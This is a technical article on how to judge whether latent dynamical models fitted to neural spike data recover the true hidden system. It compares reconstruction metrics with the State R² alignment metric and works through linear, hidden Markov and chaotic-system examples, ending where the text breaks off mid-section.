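# Does a Learned Latent State Match the True Hidden System? Reconstruction Metrics and State-Alignment Metrics

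## Models of hidden dynamics and what a good fit measures

A latent dynamical model treats a series of measurements as the output of a few hidden variables that change over time by fixed rules. Researchers use these models in fluid dynamics and finance, and neuroscientists fit them to brain recordings. Electrodes implanted in the cortex pick up the electrical pulses, called spikes, of about a hundred neurons at once. The neurons' joint activity usually varies along far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, which suggests that a small hidden system drives it. The rules of that system might explain how the circuit holds a memory or guides an arm.

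Nobody can record the hidden variables directly, so researchers train a model to reproduce the spikes and then examine the model's internal variables, hoping that a model that reproduces the spikes accurately also matches the hidden system. Reconstruction metrics measure how well the model's output matches neural activity, while state-alignment metrics measure how well its hidden variables match the true ones. The true variables are available only in simulations, where the researcher built the system and knows its states, inputs and rules, together called the ground truth.

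### From hidden state to spikes

The usual model takes three lines:

dz/dt = f(z, u)

n = exp(g(z))

y ~ Poisson(n)

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, introduce a model of this form with a circuit that stores one bit. The input u is a brief positive or negative pulse, and the circuit must store the sign of the most recent one. The latent state z is a single number here. The dynamics f, also called the vector field, give how fast and in which direction z moves from each value for a given input. Between pulses, f has two stable fixed points, values at which z stays still and to which it returns after a small nudge. One encodes that the last pulse was positive, and the other that it was negative. A large enough pulse pushes z across the unstable point between them, and z settles at the other stable point.

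The readout g links z to the neurons. As a made-up example, suppose the stable points lie at z = +1 and z = −1, and two neurons have log firing rates of ln 10 + z and ln 10 − z. The exponential keeps every rate above zero. After a positive pulse, z settles at +1, so the first neuron fires at 10e ≈ 27 spikes per second and the second at 10/e ≈ 3.7. The rate n gives only the expected number of spikes. In a 20-millisecond window the first neuron should produce 0.54 spikes on average, and a Poisson distribution with that mean gives no spikes 58% of the time. The recorded counts y are therefore noisy measurements of the rates, which depend on z, and in this circuit the pulse u affects the spikes only through z.

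A hat marks the model's version of each quantity: ẑ for its latent state, f̂ for its dynamics, n̂ for its predicted rates.

### The sequential autoencoder

*LFADS* (Sussillo, Abbott and colleagues, 2016), short for Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems, adapted the sequential autoencoder to spike data. A sequential autoencoder is a network that compresses a recording into a short code and then reconstructs the recording from that code. *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* (Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath, 2022) uses a simpler version.

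The encoder, a recurrent network, reads the spike counts of one short recording (70 time bins) forwards and backwards, and a linear map turns its final activity into an initial latent state ẑ₀. The dynamics f̂ then generate a trajectory from ẑ₀, computing each state from the one before without further access to the spikes. At every time step, the readout converts the latent state into predicted rates, n̂ₜ = exp(Wẑₜ + b). Training adjusts the encoder, dynamics and readout together to maximize the probability of the observed spikes under these rates.

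This arrangement constrains f̂, which has to generate 70 steps of activity from a single starting point. However, the training objective has no term for the true latent state. LFADS also loosens the constraint somewhat. Its encoder gives a probability distribution for the initial state instead of a single value, and another network can feed an inferred input û into the dynamics at each time step, with a penalty when û deviates from a preset distribution.

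f̂ is commonly one of two kinds of network. One is the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which computes the next latent state directly, as a learned blend of the current state and a candidate for the new one. Its number of hidden units sets both the dimension of the latent state and the complexity of the rules it can express.

A neural ODE (ordinary differential equation) outputs the latent state's rate of change, and a numerical solver adds up those changes to reach the next state. Because a separate network computes the rate of change, the dynamics can be complex even when the latent state has only two or three dimensions.

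### Three scores for reconstruction

The Poisson negative log-likelihood is the training objective computed on held-out data. For a bin with predicted count r and observed count y, it equals r − y ln r + ln(y!), and the score is the average over all bins and neurons. If the first neuron of the memory circuit spikes once in a 20-millisecond bin, the penalty is 1.15 for a model that predicted 0.54 spikes and 2.40 for one that predicted 0.1. Lower is better, but even the true rates would not score zero, because spikes are random. You therefore can't tell from the score alone how far a model is from the best attainable score.

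Rate R² avoids that trouble by leaving out the spikes. It is the share of the variance in the true, noiseless firing rates that the predicted rates explain. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting each neuron's average rate scores 0. Papers differ in how they combine neurons. In 2022, Versteeg and colleagues took the plain average of the neurons' R² values. The 2026 toolkit of Versteeg and colleagues weights each neuron by the variance of its rate, so that neurons that barely respond to the task don't lower the score much. The difference can be large. If one neuron has rate variance 9 and R² 0.95, and another has variance 1 and R² 0.25, the plain average is 0.60 and the weighted average is 0.88.

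Co-smoothing tests whether a model can predict neurons it is not reading. During training the model has access to all the neurons. At test time it receives only the spikes of the "held-in" neurons and must predict the rates of the "held-out" ones, which stops it from scoring well by copying its input. Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, made this the main score of a public competition, in the form

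bits per spike = [ℒ(n̂; y) − ℒ(n̄; y)] / (S ln 2)

Here y stands for the held-out neurons' spike counts and S for their total number of spikes. ℒ(n̂; y) is the Poisson log-likelihood of those counts under the model's rates, summed over neurons and time bins. ℒ(n̄; y) is the same quantity under a flat prediction, which assigns each neuron its mean rate in every bin. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. If the held-out neurons fire 1,000 spikes and the model's log-likelihood is 240 higher than the flat prediction's, the score is 240/(1,000 × ln 2), or 0.346 bits per spike. A negative score means that the flat prediction fit the counts better than the model did.

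That 0.346 is the score of AutoLFADS, a descendant of LFADS, on MC_Maze, the benchmark's best-known dataset. The dataset contains recordings of 182 neurons in a monkey's motor and premotor cortex, made while the animal reached through a virtual maze in 108 configurations. Pei and colleagues held out 45 of the neurons and gave the models the other 137 as input. AutoLFADS was the best of the five baselines. Smoothing each spike train over time scored 0.211, and Gaussian process factor analysis, the weakest, scored 0.187. Such scores can rank models within a dataset but can't be compared across datasets. For example, AutoLFADS scored 0.181 on recordings from the frontal cortex, though it was again the best of the five.

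Rate R² is the only one of the three scores that needs ground truth, in the form of noiseless rates that no laboratory can record. The other two need only spikes, so researchers can use them on recordings from a real brain.

The benchmark also gives a first reason to doubt that a high score means a model has recovered the hidden dynamics. The Neural Data Transformer, which generates rates without any explicit dynamics model, placed second on MC_Maze with 0.329. It has no f̂ that could be right or wrong, yet it scored within 0.02 of the winner. Pei and colleagues wanted a score that was neutral about a model's internal structure, because models built on quite different assumptions can all look correct. That neutrality is a reasonable design choice, but it means the score carries little information about the structure.

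### One system in two sets of coordinates

The deeper reason is mathematical, and a linear system without inputs or noise is enough to show it. Let the latent state follow zₜ₊₁ = Azₜ, and let the log rates be Czₜ. Now pick any invertible matrix M and describe the same state by new coordinates w = Mz. Since z = M⁻¹w,

wₜ₊₁ = Mzₜ₊₁ = MAzₜ = (MAM⁻¹)wₜ

log rates = Czₜ = (CM⁻¹)wₜ

The transition matrix MAM⁻¹ and readout CM⁻¹ thus define a second model. If it starts from w₀ = Mz₀, its predicted log rates after t steps are CM⁻¹(MAM⁻¹)ᵗMz₀. Every M⁻¹M cancels, which leaves CAᵗz₀, the first model's prediction. The two models predict the same rates at every step, so each possible spike train has the same probability under both, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

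Take a case with two latent variables and two neurons. Let A have the rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), so that each variable decays on its own, and let C have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Choose M with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Then MAM⁻¹ has the rows (0.9, −0.4) and (0, 0.5), and CM⁻¹ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 0). Starting from z₀ = (1, 1):

| Step | First model's state z | Second model's state w | Log rates from either model |
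|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 1 | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.4, 0.5) | (0.9, 1.4) |
| 2 | (0.81, 0.25) | (1.06, 0.25) | (0.81, 1.06) |

An analyst who had only the second model might report that the second hidden variable suppresses the first with a strength of 0.4. But the two variables do not interact in the first model, so the coupling depends on the choice of coordinates. Both models have the same eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5, which determine how fast activity decays, and an analyst can safely interpret those.

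Random noise in the latent state changes nothing essential. *Probing the relationship* is one of several papers to point this out for the linear models in common use for neural populations:

 the paper, in full *Probing the relationship between linear dynamical systems and low-rank recurrent neural network* (2021), requires only that the noise covariances change along with A and C. A tutorial, DePasquale Lab's *Understanding Non-Identifiability in Linear Dynamical Systems*, checks the claim numerically. It builds a system with three latent variables and eight observed ones, simulates 200 time steps, and rewrites the model with six different matrices M. All six copies have the log-likelihood of the original, −826.154686, to every printed digit, and the eigenvalues agree up to rounding error.

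### A different system with the same output

The ambiguity so far is harmless, because the two models describe the same system. Rajendran, Reizinger and colleagues (2023), in *An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems*, note that even exact knowledge of how a linear system's outputs respond to its inputs determines the system only up to such a matrix M. They assume that the system is controllable and observable, meaning that inputs can reach every part of the latent state and every part affects the output.

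Without observability, there is a worse ambiguity. Suppose the example above had a third latent variable that decays at any speed and has zero weight in the readout. The predicted rates would not change, but the system would have a third eigenvalue, and no invertible M turns two variables into three. It would therefore be a different system with the same output, and an analyst who studied it would describe a process that does not exist.

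This happens in trained models. In *When predict can also explain*, Dabholkar and Barak (2024) generated spikes from a hidden Markov model, a system that jumps between a few discrete states with fixed probabilities, where each state gives every neuron its own chance of spiking. Their "teacher" had four states and cycled through them with a little noise. They trained 400 "student" models of the same type, with 4 to 15 states, on the teacher's spikes, and all 400 had high co-smoothing scores. They then predicted the teacher's latent state from each student's, and each student's from the teacher's. Predicting the teacher's state worked about equally well for all the students, and better the higher the co-smoothing score. The error in predicting the students' states varied widely and had little to do with the score, which suggests that all the students contained the true system but some also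 contained a good deal that the teacher lacked.

One of the bad students had eight states. It contained the four-step cycle, plus extra states that led into the cycle and out of it again. Each extra state gave the neurons the same spiking probabilities as one of the true states, so the detours did not worsen prediction. Having more states than necessary does not by itself make a student bad, since one good student had ten states but seldom visited the extra ones. Dabholkar and Barak also found that larger students tended to score slightly better on co-smoothing, which is a drawback of choosing a model by that score.

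### Aligning before comparing

A fair comparison of latent states must ignore a change of coordinates but still detect a different system. Subtracting one state from the other fails because the difference can come from the coordinates alone. In the table, the first coordinate starts at 1 in one model and at 2 in the other, even though the system is the same. An analyst must therefore first align the states by fitting a map from one set to the other, and then measure what the map leaves unexplained.

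The alignment error depends on which maps are allowed. The DePasquale Lab tutorial aligns its six copies using only rotation and reflection. For five of them, the remaining error is just rounding error. The sixth has a relative error of 0.71, even though it is still the same system, because its axes were stretched and shrunk, which rotation and reflection cannot undo. But a map flexible enough to bend the latent space arbitrarily could hide real differences.

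For the models described here, it is natural to compare latent states up to an affine map. Suppose the true latent state z gives log rates Cz + d, the model's latent state ẑ gives Ĉẑ + d̂, and the model's readout is injective, meaning that different latent states always give different rates. If the rates match, then Ĉẑ = Cz + d − d̂, and solving for ẑ gives a matrix times z plus a constant, which is an affine map. Theorems on recovering the hidden system using interventions, such as the one in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026), also determine the latent state only up to an affine map. State R², the main state-alignment metric, fits an affine map from the true latent state to the model's before scoring the match.

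## State R²: definition, worked example and blind spots

Versteeg and colleagues introduced State R² in 2022 to detect latent activity that the true system lacks and that does not affect the readout's output. Reconstruction metrics cannot detect this error. State R² measures how much of the model's latent activity the true state can explain.

### Computing the score

Stack the true states from every time bin of every trial into a matrix Z, with one row per bin and one column per true variable. Stack the model's states into Ẑ in the same order. Then:

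1. Append a column of ones to Z, which gives Z₁. The ones allow the fit to include a constant shift.
2. Find the weights W that make Z₁W as close as possible to Ẑ in squared error. This is ordinary least squares, and the solution is W = Z₁⁺Ẑ. The pseudoinverse Z₁⁺ equals (Z₁ᵀZ₁)⁻¹Z₁ᵀ when no column of Z₁ is a combination of the others.
3. For each coordinate i of the model's state, compute R²ᵢ, which is 1 minus the variance of the residual divided by the variance of ẑᵢ.

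There remains the matter of combining the D̂ coordinates into one number, and here the published versions differ:

plain average: State R² = (1/D̂) Σᵢ R²ᵢ

variance-weighted: State R² = Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ) R²ᵢ / Σᵢ Var(ẑᵢ)

*Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) gives the plain average in its appendix, as the 2022 paper did. The 2026 toolkit of Versteeg and colleagues and its preprint, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, use the weighted form. The fit explains a variance of Var(ẑᵢ)R²ᵢ in coordinate i, so the weighted score is the share of the model's total latent variance that the fit explains. The 2022 paper describes State R² this way in words, although its formula is the plain average. State R² values from two papers may therefore differ in formula and not be directly comparable.

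*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) defined the weighted form before it had its current name. The paper's version applies to any two sets of network activity and uses centered data instead of the column of ones. Kornblith et al. knew of no earlier work that used linear regression to measure the similarity of network representations.

### An invented coordinate, worked by hand

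A simple example of State R² uses four time bins and one true variable, z. The model's latent state has two coordinates. The first equals z, and the second, w, alternates on its own and has zero weight in the readout.

| Time bin | True state z | Model's first coordinate | Model's second coordinate, w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

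Both z and w have mean 0, with variance 1 for z and v = 0.25 for w. Least squares predicts the first coordinate perfectly, so its R² is 1. For the second, w, the best slope is the sum of the products zw divided by the sum of z², or (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0. The true state therefore doesn't help predict w, so the R² for w is 0.

The weighted State R² is (1 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, or 1/(1 + v) in general. The unweighted average is 0.5. Rate R² is 1 because the readout uses only the first coordinate, which is correct.

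Dividing w by five makes it alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 and lowers its variance v to 0.01. The predicted rates and the plain average don't change, but the weighted score rises to 1/1.01, or 0.99. The model is no better, because this is only a change of coordinates like the ones in the previous section, and the same superfluous variable still follows the same rule. Scaling w up to a variance of 9 would instead lower the score to 0.1.

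Weighting by variance works less well for latent states than for firing rates, because a low-variance latent coordinate may be an invented dimension, which the metric is meant to detect. A weighted score of 0.99 is compatible with any number of invented dimensions, provided their combined variance is small enough.

The plain average has a different weakness in that it depends on the choice of axes. In the original model, with v = 0.25, rotating the latent space by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates (z + w)/√2 and (z − w)/√2. Each has variance 0.625, of which z accounts for 0.5, so each has an R² of 0.8. The rotation raises the plain average from 0.5 to 0.8, while the weighted score remains 0.8.

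### What the score is invariant to

Both forms are unchanged by any invertible affine change to the true state. If you replace z with Az + b, the columns of the new Z₁ span the same space as the old ones, so the least-squares fit is the same. The linear example in the previous section shows why this invariance is needed.

The weighted form stays the same when the model's state is shifted, rotated or uniformly scaled. The constant term absorbs a shift. Rotation turns the residuals and the states together, so their total squared lengths don't change, and uniform scaling multiplies the residual and total variance by the same factor. Stretching one direction more than another changes the score, as the shrinking w showed. The plain average stays the same when each coordinate is rescaled separately, but rotation can change it, as just shown.

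This asymmetry is awkward because a linear dynamical model is determined only up to an invertible matrix, which may stretch the state. Kornblith and colleagues nonetheless argue against similarity scores that ignore stretching, because neural network training is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and networks trained from different random starts on the same images end up with similar large principal components (the directions along which activity varies most). A score that ignores scale would treat two networks that agree only in their large components the same as two that agree only in their small ones.

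That argument is good for comparing image classifiers, where the large components are known to be reproducible. It is weaker for latent dynamics, because a low-variance direction can determine what the system does next. In the one-bit memory circuit, for example, a small displacement near the unstable point determines which of the two memories the circuit settles into.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is unaffected by stretching either the true variables or the model variables. It finds the combination of true variables and the combination of model variables that correlate most strongly, then repeats this for each next pair. A common summary averages the squared correlations over the dimensions of the smaller of the two spaces. But this would give the model with the invented coordinate a perfect 1, because the true state's only dimension correlates perfectly with a combination of model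 variables, and the average leaves out w. So CCA in this form can't replace State R², even though it removes the dependence on units.

### Why the direction of the map matters

State R² measures how well the true state predicts the model's state. The score falls when the model contains activity that the true state can't predict, but not when the model lacks a true variable. Suppose the true state consists of two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each with variance 1, and the model's only latent variable is z₁. The true state predicts the model's state perfectly, so State R² is 1 even though the model lacks z₂.

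Regressing in the other direction, to predict the true state from the model's state, reverses the result. The model's z₁ explains all of the true z₁ and none of z₂, so the score is 0.5. However, this reverse score doesn't penalize the invented w. The model that includes it scores 1, because a regression that predicts z from (z, w) can give w a weight of zero.

Versteeg and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model can reach a high State R² trivially if its latent state is a low-dimensional projection of the true one, so they also required good reconstruction. Suppose z₁ drives one neuron and z₂ another, with equally variable rates. The model that lacks z₂ can do no better than predict the second neuron's mean rate, so its Rate R² is 0.5, which reveals the omission. A good Rate R² rules out the omission of anything that visibly affects the neurons, and a good State R² limits how much the model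 has added. Together, the metrics still can't detect the omission of a true variable that affects neither the recorded neurons nor the rest of the latent state, but no model could learn such a variable from the recording.

In Dabholkar and Barak's experiment with hidden Markov models, predicting the student's state from the teacher's, as State R² does, separated the good students from the bad, but predicting the teacher's state from the student's did not.

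The direction of the mapping also matters when plotting trajectories. A map from the model's state space into the true one can discard activity the model has added, so the plotted trajectories may match closely even when the model has invented a lot of activity. *Exploring the suitability of piecewise-linear dynamical system models for cognitive neural dynamics* begins its comparison by mapping in this direction, as Versteeg and colleagues do for some of the plots in the toolkit. In 2022, Versteeg and colleagues instead drew the true trajectories in the model's space, using the map from State R², which made the superfluous activity of their GRU models easy to see.

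Some scores have no direction. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues recommend for comparing networks, measures whether pairs of data points that are similar in one system are also similar in the other. It is 0.97 for the model with the invented w at v = 0.25 and 0.71 for the model that lacks z₂. Both errors lower the score, so you can't tell from the value which one occurred. The difference matters because a model that lacks a variable may need more capacity, while one with an invented variable may already have too much.

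### Curved relabelings

An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift a latent space but can't bend it. Suppose the model's state is ẑ = z³, where the true state z follows a standard normal distribution. The cube root of ẑ recovers z, so the model's state loses no information. A readout that takes the cube root and then applies the true readout will predict every rate exactly.

The covariance of z and z³ is the average of z⁴, which is 3, so the best affine prediction of z³ from z is 3z. This prediction has variance 9, and z³ has variance 15 (the average of z⁶), so State R² is 9/15, or 0.6. All of the model's latent activity is a function of the true state, but a reader who took the score at face value would conclude that 40% of it was invented.

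The penalty also depends on which states the system visits. If z were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the cube would score 0.84. In a memory circuit where z is always 1 or −1, cubing changes nothing and the score is 1. State R² therefore depends on the trajectories as well as the model, so the same model can score differently when the task changes.

One view is that the 0.6 is a false alarm, because bending the coordinates leaves the essential features of the dynamics intact. This holds for any smooth relabeling with a smooth inverse, such as ẑ = z + z³, which scores 0.73. By the chain rule, dẑ/dt = (1 + 3z²) dz/dt, and since the factor 1 + 3z² is never zero, the relabeled system is at rest exactly when the original is. Stable points remain stable, and small disturbances around them die out at the same rate. A researcher who wants to know how many memories a circuit can hold therefore has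 no reason to penalize such a model. The pure cube is a slightly worse relabeling because its factor, 3z², vanishes at z = 0 and can create a fixed point there that the true system lacks.

*The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* separates dynamics from geometry in its model of decision-making. One latent variable follows its own dynamics, and each neuron has a separate tuning function that converts the variable into a firing rate. Together, the tuning functions determine the shape of the path that population activity traces, so two simulated datasets can have identical dynamics and different geometry, or the reverse. On this account, a curved path in neural space reflects the neurons' tuning and is not by itself evidence about the dynamics.

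The opposing view is that geometry can be meaningful. Versteeg and colleagues concede that a nonlinear relation between two equivalent systems can lead a metric to indicate invented features when there are none. But they also caution that differences in geometry sometimes reflect different solutions to a task, citing recent work that found this. Their toolkit includes both linear and nonlinear measures and lets the user choose.

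Looking at the readouts can settle much of this dispute. If the true system and the model both have linear readouts to the log rates, as in most of the toolkit, then ẑ = z³ cannot fit well, because the predicted log rates would be linear in z³ while the true ones are linear in z. A model with linear readouts can fit perfectly and still contain a curved copy of the state only if it keeps the curve in an extra coordinate, for example ẑ = (z, z²) with a readout that uses only z. If z is standard normal, z² has variance 2 and no correlation with z, so the weighted State R² is 1/3. A nonlinear map from z could predict z² exactly and score 1.

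That value of 1 does not seem like the better answer, because the model has a whole plane of latent states and rules for moving around all of it, while the data test those rules only along one parabola. Elsewhere in the plane, the model may have fixed points that correspond to nothing in the true system. So with linear readouts, a low State R² is worth taking seriously even when the unexplained activity is a function of the true state.

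The affine score becomes ambiguous when the readout is nonlinear. Assumptions about noise may still justify it. For example, the theorem in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* requires noise of constant size in the latent state, and cubing the state would make the noise vary across the state space. Without such assumptions, it makes sense to also fit a flexible map from the true state and report both scores. Activity that even the flexible map can't predict on new trials is unrelated to the true state, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of the mismatch could be due to curvature.

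### Matching states, different rules

The formula for State R² does not include the dynamics f. Shuffling the rows of Z and Ẑ in the same way destroys their time order but leaves the weights, each row's residual and the score unchanged. The score therefore measures whether the two systems are in corresponding states at the same moments, but not what dynamics produced those states or what either system would do from a state that isn't in the recording.

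State R² doesn't compare dynamics directly, which matters most when a model can infer its own inputs. In the toolkit, Versteeg and colleagues found models whose latent activity was almost identical to the truth but whose dynamics had none of the relevant fixed points, because inferred inputs produced that activity. They say that all their metrics are limited by relying on trajectories and rates, and they would like to compare the vector fields directly. That is difficult for the GRU networks that supply their ground truth but feasible for networks whose vector field can be evaluated at any point.

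### Scoring a model in practice

The 2022 and 2023 formulas use the same states to fit the map and to score it. These states come from validation trials, which the model was not trained on. For unrelated data, a regression on D true variables with T independent samples explains about D/(T − 1) of the variance by chance. This hardly matters in the 2022 study, because its validation set had 320 segments. Even if each segment counted as only one independent sample, three true variables would explain less than 1% of the variance by chance.

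The toolkit differs because its "true state" is the activity of all the hidden units of a network trained on a task. With 100 units and 320 independent samples, chance alone gives an R² of 0.31. With 319 units, the regression would fit any latent state perfectly, including random numbers. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that a score unaffected by any invertible linear change of a representation cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are data points.

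The solution is to fit the map on some trials and score it on others. In 2023 Versteeg and colleagues did this for a different measure, how well a linear decoder predicts a monkey's hand velocity from the model's firing rates. The split has to be by trial because neighboring time bins are nearly identical, so a random split over bins would put near-copies of the same state in both sets.

Even on separate trials, a score can be high because of a time course that all trials share. Many tasks have one, such as a burst of activity after the starting signal. A shuffled baseline measures its contribution by pairing the model's states from each trial with the true states from another trial, refitting the map, and scoring it again. Suppose the shared time course accounts for 60% of the model's latent variance and the shuffled score is 0.6. A real score of 0.8 then means that the true state explains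 only half of the variation between trials, since (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Models that receive the true system's inputs need a similar check. On a simulated reaching task in the toolkit, even a linear model that had failed on simpler tasks seemed to capture the broad structure of the true states. Versteeg and colleagues explain that all the models received the true inputs, which varied richly over time, and could have taken much of the structure from them. Testing an untrained model with the same inputs would show how much of the structure comes from the inputs alone.

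A true state with many dimensions causes another problem, which neither separate trials nor shuffling removes. State R² is unaffected by any invertible change of the true state, so it counts a true direction with tiny variance as much as the main one. Suppose the true state is (z₁, z₂), where z₁ has variance 1 and z₂ has variance 0.0001, and the model's state is (z₁, 100z₂). Half of the variance in the model's state then comes from a negligible component of the true state, yet State R² is 1. A trained network with hundreds of units has many such low-variance directions, and together they may be able to reproduce almost any spurious activity in a model's latent state, particularly if that activity is a function of the task's inputs.

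One precaution is to keep only the leading principal components of the true state, enough to cover, say, 99% of its variance, and see how far the score falls. Singular vector CCA, one of the methods that Kornblith and colleagues review, trims both representations this way. The cutoff is arbitrary and can remove a low-variance direction that the true system uses, so the scores with and without trimming are both worth reporting. Listing the R² and variance of each principal component of the model's state also helps, because a low-variance dimension with no counterpart in the true state barely affects the variance-weighted total but is obvious in the list.

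### Other alignment scores

Input R², which the toolkit uses to grade inferred inputs, predicts the true inputs from the inferred ones, the opposite direction from State R². A model that infers the right input plus a spurious one therefore still scores 1. Linear probes work in the same direction as Input R², using a linear regression or classifier to predict one known variable from a model's internal state. A successful probe shows that the state contains that variable in a linearly readable form, but not what else the state contains, so a model with a good probe result can still have a low State R².

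A stricter comparison does not allow coordinates to be mixed. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* pairs each true variable with one model variable, choosing the pairing that makes the external inputs' effects on the two sets most similar. It then fits one scale and one shift per pair, from true to inferred, and reports the correlation. If the true variables z₁ and z₂ are independent with variance 1, and the model's variables are z₁ + z₂ and z₂, State R² is 1 but the correlation for the first pair is only 0.71. The stricter comparison is appropriate when each variable has its own meaning, such as the activity of a particular stimulation site, and the data can determine the individual variables. For models fitted to passive recordings, it would usually give a lower score just because the choice of axes is arbitrary.

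| Score | Direction of the fitted map | Permitted map | What lowers the score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State R² | True state to model's state | Any affine map | Invented latent activity, curved relabeling | True variables that the model lacks |
| Input R² | Inferred inputs to true inputs | Any affine map | True inputs that the model failed to infer | Spurious extra inputs |
| Linear probe | Model's state to a chosen true variable | Any affine map, often with a penalty on large weights | A variable that is absent or only nonlinearly encoded | Everything else in the model's state |
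| Permutation-and-scale matching | Each true variable to its partner in the model | One scale and one shift per pair | Any mixing of variables, even a harmless rotation | Differences in order, scale and offset |

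## Simulated chaotic systems: good fits with the wrong latent states

Versteeg and colleagues devised State R² for a 2022 experiment that compared GRUs with neural ODEs on five simulated systems. All five are chaotic, meaning they follow fixed rules without randomness, but small differences between starting states grow exponentially. Their trajectories never repeat, yet they stay on a bounded set of states called an attractor.

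Three of the systems have three variables. The Lorenz system is a simplified model of atmospheric convection, and its attractor looks like a pair of butterfly wings. The Arneodo system derives from a model of interacting species. The Rössler system traces a flat spiral that occasionally lifts up and folds back. The other two systems have ten variables. Mackey–Glass describes a physiological circuit with delayed feedback, and Mac Arthur describes five species competing for five resources.

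The researchers simulated a long trajectory of each system and used a random linear readout to turn it into the log firing rates of 10 neurons, or 100 for the ten-variable systems and a second Arneodo dataset. They drew Poisson spikes from these rates and split them into 1,600 segments of 70 time bins, using 1,280 for training. Seventy bins cover about two cycles of the Arneodo and Rössler systems and one cycle of the Lorenz system. All the models were sequential autoencoders that differed in the type and size of their dynamics network, and the researchers trained each one from five random initializations.

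On the 10-neuron Arneodo data, a GRU needed 10 latent dimensions to fit as well as a neural ODE with three. The three-dimensional neural ODE also had the highest State R² of any model, 0.94. The GRUs' State R² changed little with size and peaked at 0.69, with 50 dimensions. So even for that GRU, the best affine map from the true state left 31% of the latent variance unexplained, although the large GRUs predicted the firing rates accurately.

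The pattern was weaker on the Rössler and Lorenz data, where the GRUs' State R² rose with size before leveling off, but the three-dimensional neural ODE still scored highest on both. Neural ODEs also needed fewer dimensions than GRUs on the 100-neuron datasets, and their latent trajectories were more accurate.

The parameter counts explain part of the difference. The dynamics of a three-unit GRU have only 36 parameters, compared with 899 for the three-dimensional neural ODE with its 128 hidden units. A 10-unit GRU has 330, which was evidently enough to match the neural ODE's fit, but reaching that number required seven latent dimensions that the true system lacks.

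The test somewhat favors neural ODEs because most of the true systems are ordinary differential equations, so it is weak evidence about which network suits a real brain. It is much better evidence that a model can fit well with the wrong latent states, since one clear example is enough to show that.

### Choosing the dimension by likelihood

With a brain recording, a researcher would have to choose the model's size by the likelihood of held-out spikes instead of by State R². This would have worked for neural ODEs on the Arneodo and Rössler data, where the likelihood improved steeply up to three dimensions, the true number, and then flattened.

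On the Lorenz data, choosing the model with the best fit would have meant choosing a worse match to the hidden system. Neural ODEs with five and ten dimensions fit substantially better than those with three, but the three-dimensional ones had the highest State R².

Versteeg and colleagues suspect that chaos is responsible. If the encoder places the initial state slightly wrong, the error grows, and extra dimensions may let the model correct it. In support, they cite the rates at which nearby trajectories separate, which are 0.076 for Rössler, 0.243 for Arneodo and 1.091 for Lorenz (other papers put the Lorenz figure near 0.9). The ordering fits their explanation, but the comparison is rough. Each rate is per unit of that system's own time, and a Lorenz segment covers one cycle instead of two, so errors have fewer cycles to grow.

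### Fixed points and their eigenvalues

To compare the rules as well as the states, Versteeg and colleagues looked at the fixed points. Close to a fixed point, the dynamics are nearly linear, so a small displacement δ becomes about Jδ after one time step, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the next state with respect to the current one. Displacements along an eigenvector of J grow if its eigenvalue has magnitude above 1 and shrink if the magnitude is below 1. If the eigenvalues are complex, the state circles the fixed point as it moves in or out. The eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so they can be compared without alignment.

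The Arneodo system is simple enough to work out by hand:

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = z

dz/dt = 5.5x − 4.5y − z − x³

The system's fixed points satisfy y = z = 0 and 5.5x = x³. There are three, at x = 0 and x ≈ ±2.35. In continuous time, the eigenvalues at x = 0 solve λ³ + λ² + 4.5λ − 5.5 = 0 and are about 0.89 and −0.94 ± 2.30i, so trajectories spiral in toward this point and then leave along a single direction. At the outer two points, the eigenvalues solve λ³ + λ² + 4.5λ + 11 = 0 and are about −1.83 and 0.41 ± 2.42i, so trajectories fall onto a surface and spiral outward on it. Over a time step Δt, each λ becomes exp(λΔt). With Δt = 0.1, the eigenvalue 0.89 becomes 1.09 (growth) and −1.83 becomes 0.83 (decay).

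To find a trained model's fixed points, the researchers took 1,024 states from its latent trajectories and adjusted each one by gradient descent until the model's dynamics barely changed it. Every model that fit well had three fixed points on the Arneodo and Lorenz data and one on the Rössler data, so counting them would not have distinguished the good models from the bad.

The eigenvalues did distinguish the models. Those of the three-dimensional neural ODEs were mostly close to the true ones. The large GRUs, with 10 dimensions for Arneodo and 25 for the other two systems, had many extra attracting directions, along which any displacement dies out. The encoder can therefore start a trajectory far from the attractor, and the trajectory will still converge to it. Plots of the GRUs' latent states show these long approach paths. The true system has no such paths, but the model can still fit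 well if they have little effect on its readout. Ten-dimensional neural ODEs usually had the core eigenvalues right but added decaying oscillations that the true system lacks.

Every model did poorly on the central fixed point of the Lorenz system, which few trajectories pass close to, and none found the second fixed point of the Rössler system. The Rössler equations put that point at about (5.7, −28.5, 28.5), far from the attractor, which circles the other fixed point near the origin. The models failed because the recordings contain almost no information about the dynamics in those places, not because of their architecture. A State R² computed from the same trajectories therefore provides almost no information about those dynamics either.

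### Which parts of the neural ODE matter

A neural ODE differs from a GRU in several ways, so Versteeg and colleagues removed its features one at a time and retrained it on the Arneodo data. They began with a version that works in discrete steps:

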